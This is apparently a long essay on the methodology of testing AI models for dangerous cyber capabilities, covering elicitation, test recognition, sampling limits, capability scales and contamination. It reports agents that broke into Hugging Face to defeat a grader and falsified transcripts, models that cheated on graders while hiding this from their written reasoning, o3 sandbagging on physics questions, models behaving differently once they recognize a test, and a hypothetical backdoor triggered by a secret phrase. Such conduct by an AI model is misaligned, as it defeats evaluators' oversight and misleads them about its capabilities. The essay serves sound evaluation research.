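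In its first account, published within days, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a second check on whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way, so they looked for a way around it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

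If OpenAI had kept only the success rate, an agent that submitted one of those flags would have counted as a success, just like an agent that had done the task. An agent still working on the Hugging Face intrusion when its time ran out would have counted as a failure. By OpenAI's account, the intrusion did not improve the score, so nobody could have inferred from the score that it had happened. The most serious attack came largely from agents working on tasks where every earlier model had scored zero.

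The incident also undermines the confidence intervals and the formula for repeated attempts, because both assume that runs are independent. Agents passed on what they had discovered, and some sacrificed their own chance of success to run experiments for the others, so a hundred such runs are closer to one large attempt than to a hundred separate ones.

In one respect, though, the incident is better evidence of capability than any ExploitGym score. The agents found new flaws in real systems that nobody had built for a test, without access to the source code, and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI concluded from this that the abilities measured in simulated networks do apply in the real world. This inference is sound, because a working attack shows that the agents have the capability.

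The attack is a weaker guide to what a single agent could do, because hundreds of agents cooperated and those that drove it used an enormous amount of computation. We also can't infer from it how often a released product would behave this way. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That finding is about the models' tendency, and they may be just as able to compromise infrastructure as before.

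### False failures and elicitation

Testers reduce false failures through elicitation, which means repairing the tools, rewriting the prompt, switching off filters, increasing the computing budget or training the model further, then testing it again. If the model does better, the earlier score was too low.

A small fix to the test setup is sometimes enough to raise a model's score. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at the nonprofit Transluce, who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Epoch, a research institute, found that better scaffolds could raise the performance of leading models on a coding benchmark by as much as 20%. Prompts can also cause problems, especially when several people have written them. In one test, the benchmark's instructions were to abstain in certain cases, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged the agent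 to return as much as it could.

AISI researchers found that two kinds of refusal had led them to underestimate models on a cyber test. In a hard refusal, the model abruptly ends the attempt. In a soft refusal, it stops engaging with the task without explaining why, so it looks the same in a table of results as a model that got stuck.

The computing budget may matter most, because it affects every long task. A 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues, *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, tested how agents' performance changed with their token budget. Kirgis and colleagues report that it rose "log-linearly" up to 50 million tokens, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. Suppose an agent completes 10 steps of a simulated attack with 500,000 tokens and 14 steps with 5 million. On a log-linear trend, it would complete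 18 steps with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million would think the agent was stuck after step 14, when it had only run out of tokens.

Whether such a result is a false failure depends on what the testers claim. It is false if they say that the model can't carry out the attack, because an attacker with a larger budget could get further, but genuine if they say only that the model can't do it with 5 million tokens. If the report leaves out the budget, readers can easily mistake the narrower claim for the broader one.

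Testers can't establish that elicitation is complete, because they can't show that no better method exists. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to rest partly on a judgement about how much harder an attacker would try than the testers did.

Elicitation can also be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI was testing models with internet access and without the developers' filters. On July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through an anonymity network. AISI regards those two choices as central to the incident. Internet access also makes it easier for models to look up answers, so a change that reduces false failures can increase false successes.

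### Models that recognize tests

All this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Models increasingly mention in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported this in 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a later experimental model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026) reported OpenAI's view that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

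Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognize a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos and found that it recognized tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning.

Recognizing a test doesn't have to change the result, however. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

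Hsu and Arnesen measured safe behaviour, not ability, so their figures don't carry over directly to tests of dangerous capabilities, though the mechanism might. A model that misjudges what a hacking test is meant to measure could hold back from the action that counts as success, and the testers would record a false failure.

Recognizing the test can also produce a false success. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

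Models' ability to recognize tests makes recent evidence that they cheat less harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report in which the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

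peralice added one line to the prompt of a task on which Fable 5.2 had cheated, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single task. Still, it suggests that part of the improvement may come from models recognizing the kind of test meant to detect cheating.

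The greatest worry for rule-out inferences is deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", in which a model fails a task it could do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of their doing so spontaneously. A possible exception is a 2025 test by Apollo Research, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer some incorrectly. Whether that counts as spontaneous depends on how strongly the test suggested a penalty.

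The evidence for sandbagging is much thinner than the evidence for cheating, which AISI saw in every model it checked. This is to be expected, since developers mostly train models to succeed at tasks. But sandbagging is also harder to detect. A cheating agent usually leaves an odd action in the log, while a deliberately wrong sum can look like an ordinary mistake.

### Checking the runs and what it costs

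Reading transcripts is the most general remedy, because it can expose both false successes and false failures. It can also be very expensive. The METR and Redwood investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered their experiments. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

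That was an extreme case. Kirgis and colleagues argue that in ordinary tests, reading a log costs much less than producing it, because the reader goes through it a few times while the agent had to process its growing history at every step. In their airline study, the researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. As AI readers, GPT-5 found 23 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 tasks that the researchers thought were fine, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. AI readers are therefore useful for listing suspect tasks, which people then have to check. People disagree too. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on only 41.

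A transcript is also an incomplete record of why a model did something. The Decoder reports that in AISI's study, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and in 40% of cases GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign that it was doing anything unauthorized. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, since they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Testers need to keep a record of the model's actions where the model can't reach it, which takes extra engineering.

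A grader can check how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI is now expanding its use of such graders in training, and also rewards models for stopping when a task is broken. Checking the process would catch many false successes, but a more complicated grader can be wrong in more ways and gives agents something new to get around. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to defeat a check of this kind, although none was in place.

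Partial credit helps with false failures. If testers divide a task into milestones, they can tell an agent that nearly finished from one that never started. AISI does this when it counts the steps completed on a cyber range. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scientific coding test that nearly every agent failed. The agents that wrote tests for their own code got further, but the success rate didn't show this. However, experts must decide on the milestones in advance, and an agent that takes a route they didn't think of may get little credit even if it was about to succeed.

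Trying several elicitation methods multiplies the number of runs. Three prompts and two scaffolds, with ten runs of each combination, require 60 runs. Trying several methods also tends to inflate the reported success rate, because testers will naturally report the best result. Suppose that all six combinations have a true success rate of 30%. There is a 62% chance that at least one succeeds in five or more of its ten runs, so the testers will probably report a rate of 50% or higher. To avoid this, they can choose the best combination and measure it again with new runs, which adds to the total.

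Testers can easily report the budget because they already know how many tokens, how much time and how many attempts they allowed. They can often also record how far the agent had got at each point in a long run. One set of runs with 100 million tokens then gives a fair estimate of the results at 1 million and 10 million, provided that the agent doesn't pace itself according to the limit. If the agent is still making progress at the end, readers can see that the failures reflect the budget.

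## What a finite set of tests shows about untested tasks

Even if testers count every run correctly, their score covers only the tasks they ran. Users of the score usually want to know about a much larger family of tasks, such as attacks on all the small company networks that someone might tell a model to target. How much the score shows about the untested tasks depends on how the testers chose their tasks and what they assume about the model.

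If testers can list the whole family of tasks and pick from it at random, they can estimate the average success rate without assuming anything about the model. A thousand random tasks will give them that rate to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, whether the family contains a hundred thousand tasks or ten billion. Random selection also exposes the lookup table that can break into only 90 networks.

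People often report the wrong uncertainty for a success rate. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's success rate on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its success rate across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, and more runs won't change that. But if the 100 tasks are a random sample from a large family, its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 79%.

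Test suites for dangerous capabilities are rarely random samples, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from. Experts write the tasks they can think of, and favour ones they can build and grade. Testers therefore need a reason other than random sampling to believe that the results apply to untested tasks.

### Testing many environments at once

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski's *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026) works out how many runs testers need under different assumptions. It defines a capability as any quantity that depends only on how a model's results are distributed on each task in a family. Examples are the average success rate in each of several settings and the success rate in the worst setting. Like the conditional analysis, this definition leaves out the model's inner workings. Testers may choose each test based on earlier results, but they can't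 look inside the model or retrain it.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know a model's success rate in m different environments. Every estimate should be within ε of the truth, and the chance that any of them is further off should be at most δ. If the environments have nothing in common, Wu and colleagues prove that the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to

m/ε².

Suppose each environment contains a single task, and a separate coin toss has set the model's success rate on it slightly above or below 50%, by about ε. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, and those runs give no information about the other environments. Looking only for the worst environment doesn't help, since any of them could be the worst.

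Testers can do much better if the environments overlap. Suppose 1,000 organisations each use a different half of the same large catalogue of software products. For each organisation, the testers want to know how often a model can break into a product chosen at random from the products that organisation uses. They can draw products from the whole catalogue and run the model on each. For any one organisation, they count a result double if the organisation uses that product and ignore it otherwise. Because each organisation uses half the catalogue, every run provides evidence about roughly 500 of them.

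In general, the testers draw tasks from one shared distribution q. To estimate the success rate in an environment with distribution p, they multiply each result by the weight p/q, which corrects for how much more or less common the task is in that environment. This works badly when some weights are very large, because a few runs then dominate the estimate. To measure this problem, Wu and colleagues average (p/q − 1)² over the tasks drawn from q for each environment. They choose q to make the largest of these averages as small as possible, and call the resulting value V. It is zero if all the environments are identical and m − 1 if no two of the m environments share a task. In the software example, the weights are always 0 or 2, so V is at most 1.

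The number of runs that is enough for all the environments is then of the order of

(1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε².

With 1,000 environments, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the two formulas give:

| | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated environments | 1,000 / 0.0025 | 400,000 |
| Overlapping environments | 2 × 9.9 / 0.0025 | about 8,000 |

At $168 per run, the median cost of a successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range, separate testing would cost $67 million and the shared test $1.3 million. The shared test still has the advantage when the constants are included. By a standard inequality, about 8,500 shared runs are enough in the software example, while testing each organisation separately to the same standard would take about 2.1 million. Doubling the number of organisations would double the runs needed for separate testing but add only about 550 to the shared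 test.

The saving depends on knowing what each environment contains, and Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator has full knowledge of the task family. A survey could establish which products hospitals use, but not which targets attackers will choose in two years. The method also treats a product as the same task wherever it is installed, which is wrong if one organisation has people watching for intruders and another doesn't. Testers can check both assumptions by testing the model directly in a few organisations' environments and comparing the results with the estimates from the shared test.

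### Claims that allow no exceptions

So far, the testers have estimated averages. Some claims are stricter because they cover every case, for example that a model always adds correctly or that no prompt will get it to produce a working attack. Wu and colleagues show that testing can't establish such claims without further assumptions, even about very small programs.

Suppose a program takes inputs of 40 binary digits and either passes or fails on each of the about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. An evaluator wants to count the failures to within 500. A coin toss decides whether the evaluator gets a perfect program or one that fails on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. Even with 270 million tests, the chance of hitting the block, if there is one, is less than one in four.

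When all the tests pass, the evaluator can't tell which of the two programs produced the results. The faulty program has more than 1,000 failures and the perfect one has none, so any estimate of the number of failures is off by more than 500 for at least one of them. Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't help, because the block of failures could be anywhere. Knowing that the program is small doesn't help either. The faulty program only has to check whether its input lies between two stored numbers, so it can be far smaller than the number of tests.

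Random sampling still gives an accurate success rate for the faulty program. The program fails on about one input in a billion, so an evaluator who reported a rate of nearly 100% would be right. The hidden block matters only if rare exceptions matter, as they often do with dangerous capabilities, where the hidden exceptions are successes. For example, a developer could train a model to help with attacks only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The model would fail almost any practical number of ordinary tests but help someone who knew the phrase on the first attempt.

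One could object that the proof concerns the worst program someone could supply, whereas ordinary training doesn't hide a model's abilities where testers won't look. A few tests can reveal much more about untested inputs if the evaluator knows something about how the program works. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a mistake can't be confined to a few of the trillion inputs. If the evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, 20 random tests therefore have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a wrong one.

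This reply is convincing for accidental errors if the assumed structure exists. Nobody has shown that language models have a structure as convenient as that of parity functions, and Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks. The reply is much weaker if someone has deliberately hidden an ability, or if a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. In those cases, the untested situations differ from the tested ones in whatever changes the model's behavior, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

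### Ability and difficulty

One common way to assume structure comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams and examiners still have to compare them. In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability θ and each question (or "item") has a difficulty b. The probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a, the discrimination, controls how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 3.

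Testers estimate all these numbers together from a table of which models solved which tasks. They can then predict how a model would do on a task it has never run, if enough other models have run it. This saves money when runs are long.

The basic formula assumes that a single ability explains performance on every task, that success rises with ability along the same S-shaped curve, and that results on different tasks are independent once we know the ability. Testers can check these assumptions together by hiding some of the results, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. Of the hidden runs with a predicted success rate of 70%, about 70% should succeed. If a model does much better than predicted on all the hacking tasks and worse on all the biology tasks, a single ability doesn't explain its performance.

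Other methods replace the single ability with a set of skills. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that evaluators should state what they mean by a capability, describe models in which a task requires either all of certain skills or any one of them. The choice can matter more than the score. Suppose two AI models take tests of four hacking skills, and that success at one skill is independent of success at the others:

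| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the four skill tests | 75% on each | 100% on three, 0% on one |
| Average score | 75% | 75% |
| Chance in an attack that needs all four skills | 32% | 0% |
| Chance in an attack that needs any one of them | 99.6% | 100% |

The average doesn't distinguish these models, although Model B lacks a skill and so can't carry out an attack that needs every skill. But testers who rely on the skill model have to be right about which skills an attack needs. They can check this by having Model B attempt the full attack. If it succeeds, there is a route that doesn't require the missing skill.

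Jo and Wilson compared several such methods on seven small open models and eight sets of language tasks. The plain average and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two sets of tasks, but item response theory gave it a higher ability on the set with harder questions. The skill-based estimates depended heavily on which skills the researchers included. When they added "world knowledge" as a separate skill, the models' estimated skill at social reasoning rose markedly, even though their answers were the same, because missing knowledge could now explain some of their failures.

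Jo and Wilson also argue that AI models violate an assumption behind all these methods, that errors are random noise. A person who misreads a question today may read it correctly tomorrow, so these errors average out. A language model may fail consistently because of the wording, the format or an irrelevant detail. Benchmark authors usually write each question once, often in a similar style, so testers can't tell from the results whether the model lacks the ability or has trouble with the style. Testers can check by writing several versions of each question, but they have to treat the versions as one cluster, because ten wordings of one task provide less evidence about a task family than ten different tasks.

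### Predicting success from a task's demands

Item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from models' results, so it cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has run. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by estimating difficulty from the text of the task.

Eighteen rubrics each describe one kind of demand a task can make, on a scale that starts at 0 and currently ends at "5 or above". Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. A language model, GPT-4o, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five human raters.

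The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale as roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model's abilities can therefore be compared directly with a task's demands. One model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics in which a typical question has demands of 2 and 1 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, so either score alone would be a poor guide to that ability.

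Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict success on individual questions from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They evaluated its predictions using AUROC. If one question is picked at random from those a language model answered correctly and another from those it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. Random predictions score 0.5, and perfect ones score 1.

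| Questions to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 |

A model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5 here, because it assigns the same chance to every question. Two predictors that used the questions' text instead of the ratings lost much more accuracy on new benchmarks. The rated demands therefore capture some of what makes questions hard for language models, including on unfamiliar tests. But with an AUROC of 0.75, the predictor still puts one pair in four in the wrong order.

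In the 2025 preprint of the same work, Zhou and colleagues report that the accuracy of predictions on new benchmarks fell mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They suggest that the questions covered too few combinations of demands and included too few that were hard enough to challenge the best models. If they're right, a broader set of questions would improve the predictions. Researchers could check this by repeating the test on left-out benchmarks.

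The method is attractive for dangerous capabilities because testers could rate tasks that would be unethical or illegal to run. This assumes that the 18 scales include whatever makes a task hard, and that success falls as the demands rise. The existing evidence is thin for this purpose. It comes from text questions with short answers, the strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, and the researchers say that tasks for agents will need more advanced grading. An attack that takes hours and hundreds of steps may fail for reasons that no scale covers, such as the agent losing track of what it has already tried. Testers could look for missing factors by predicting results on new cyber ranges before running them.

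### One number for general capability

Combining scores into one index requires the stronger assumption that a single number can summarize a model's performance across very different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It uses the same formula as item response theory, but treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they test, the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

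Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale of its capability index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. It compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an index of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The same ten-point increase in the index raises the score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a large jump in a success rate may reflect a steep benchmark more than a large improvement in the model.

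*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. To see how well the simplest version works, the researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and compared the fitted scores with the actual ones. The fit explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That's a good result for one number per model, but it's a weaker test than predicting scores on benchmarks left out of the fit.

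The exceptions matter for assessing danger. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies optimize their models for different things. If a developer trained a model heavily on computer security, a general index would underestimate its hacking ability, and testers would find out only by giving it hacking tasks. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics (*Overview*), which reduces this problem in those two fields.

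Another objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that the index can put models in roughly the right order but can't measure how much better one is than another. The gaps between models depend on the assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He is more worried that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at which newer models excel. The apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024 could therefore come partly from a change in the tests, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

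A developer who argues that a new model is less capable than an older one already judged safe needs only the order of the two models, so Lewis's objection mostly doesn't apply. The argument could still fail because of specialization, since the new model might be weaker overall but better at hacking. A developer who argues that a model is still far below a dangerous level also needs the distances between capability levels to be meaningful.

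Gaps between models are especially uncertain when a new test replaces an old one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If the two tests share a scale, a gap between models on one should correspond to an equal gap on the other. On the S-shaped scale that item response theory uses, a gap of 1 on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, which looks like a near-perfect match. But in ordinary percentages, a gap of 1 point on MMLU corresponded to 1.31 points on MMLU-Pro.

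Six models are also too few to settle the matter. Costa calculates that samples of this size can reliably detect a mismatch only if it is about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% mismatch would take 23 to 31 models that had run both versions. Testers who replace a saturated cyber range should therefore keep running old models on the new range and new models on the old one, though this costs money when the old results seem least useful. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, already uses item response models in its evaluations, so the problem affects official assessments too.

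### Stating a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson conclude from their comparison that every score depends on a theory of capability, whether or not the evaluators state it. Even evaluators who take a plain average are treating all the questions as equally informative. Jo and Wilson think no single theory is correct for every purpose, so they propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks relate to one another, and which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over. Where possible, evaluators would also repeat the analysis under another plausible theory and report any differences.

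For a cyber range, the card would have to show whether the score applies only to that network or to small company networks in general. It would also have to show whether the attack requires every step or can take several routes, and whether the testers varied the prompt and the token budget. If they hadn't varied these, readers would know that the confidence interval doesn't cover such changes.

Jo and Wilson accept that developers can use benchmarks as rough engineering tools, where some critics argue that a quick average is good enough if it helps improve a model. But they point out that people often later cite a number from a development team's dashboard as evidence about progress or safety. By then the assumptions behind the number are hard to recover, though writing them down at the start would have taken very little effort.

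Another objection is that a test only has to predict real-world outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret the score. Jo and Wilson agree that tests should ultimately be judged by those outcomes, but think an explicit theory helps identify what a score predicts and why its predictions fail. Their case is stronger for dangerous capabilities than for most others. A company can find out within weeks whether a benchmark predicts customer satisfaction, but nobody wants to wait for enough successful attacks to find out whether a hacking score predicts them. Testers therefore have to check the theory's predictions on new tasks that are safe to run.

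## Memorized answers and leaked test tasks

New tasks are a better check on a score than old ones, partly because the model may have been trained on the old ones. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many tests are posted, often with their answers. When test tasks or their answers are in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination. A contaminated score can correctly show how many tasks the model completed and still be a poor guide to how it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

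### How recall raises a score

In the simplest case, a web page in the training data contains an exact copy of a test question and its answer. The model may then reproduce the answer without working anything out, much like Block's lookup-table machine. Developers commonly try to prevent this by deleting training documents that share long runs of words with a known test. But this filter misses near copies, such as a paraphrase, a translation, or a blog post that explains which flaw to exploit in a hacking challenge without quoting the instructions.

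Developers can also raise a score by training a model on thousands of tasks of the same type as those in the test. This doesn't require any test tasks to leak, and the model may learn a real skill. But if the training covered only one style of hacking challenge, a high score on that style is weak evidence of general hacking ability.

Some algebra helps to explain the studies that follow. Suppose a model can solve a share s of the tasks by skill and remembers the answers to a share r of them. If the two are independent, its success rate is

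s + r(1 − s).

With r at 30%, a model that can solve 40% of the tasks by skill scores 58%, so memorization adds 18 points. A model that can solve 95% by skill scores 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points.

### Freshly written twins of a test

One way to measure the effect of recall is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics. They hired people to write the new test, GSM1k, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept the 1,419 of 2,108 problems on which the two answers matched. After a further quality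 review, they removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

Scores could also fall because the new problems were harder, so Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models too old to have seen GSM8K did about equally well on both sets of problems.

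The worst-affected models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests they had memorized part of it, although the relationship was loose. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

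Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the best models lost so little. Their developers might have been more careful about training data, or the models might have been good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They favoured the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula for recall also supports this explanation. The top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in 2024, so memorization could add little to their scores. A small gap therefore doesn't show that they had memorized nothing.

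A new test written to match an older one also can't detect training aimed at that type of task. GSM1k copies the style of GSM8K, so a model that had practised on a million similar problems would do equally well on both.

### Altered versions of known problems

Researchers can change the problems in an existing test instead of writing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was above the center of the distribution of scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. GPT-4o's score, however, barely fell. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

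In a separate experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced one model's accuracy by more than 65%. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning.

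That conclusion was too strong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. There were only 100 original problems, so each answer moves the original score by one percentage point, and a few lucky answers can look like memorization. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Only two models showed a change for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. However, they tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters and did not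 repeat the experiment that added irrelevant remarks to the problems.

A more drastic approach is to change the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar assumptions, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did considerably worse but did not fail completely, so they had more than memorized answers, though not a fully general skill. People who have only added in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, so such a drop doesn't show that the original success came from recall.

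Results for newer models are mixed, but the best ones handle altered problems much better than models from 2024 did. As late as April 2025, *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reported that leading models' performance could fall by more than 50% when researchers subtly changed the conditions of a well-known problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant context to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, and only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed.

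*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on harder problems, taken from an American mathematics competition for school students and reformatted in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while models with openly available parameters generally lost more. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, but these were mainly false failures, because it refused to answer, apparently mistaking the strange formatting for an attack. Reformatting is also a weak test of recall, since a model that identifies the original problem can still reproduce a memorized answer.

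Altered problems can also leak into training data. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, which became public several months before the model's training data ends in February 2025. A good result could therefore come from reasoning or from having seen the altered problems.

### Asking for what a model could not infer

Another approach is to ask a model for information it should not be able to work out. Much of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. The bug reports, the code and the human repairs have been online for years.

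Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only the project name and the bug report, and asked which file needed changing. Without seeing any code, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of the tasks. Some reports mention the file, but o3 was still right 70% of the time on reports that contained no file paths or import statements. Its accuracy was 50% on more recent reports from the same projects and 47% on reports from other popular projects.

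Because o3 did so well on the other projects, most of its success on SWE-bench Verified need not have come from seeing the test. A model that has read a lot of Python code can often guess where a bug is. If the reports in the different sets were equally informative, the gap of about 20 points is a better estimate of what o3 remembered about the test specifically.

Liang and colleagues also looked for memorized code by giving models the lines just before a repair and asking them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the human repair word for word in 31.6% of the tasks. Some of these matches could be chance, since two programmers might write the same very short repair.

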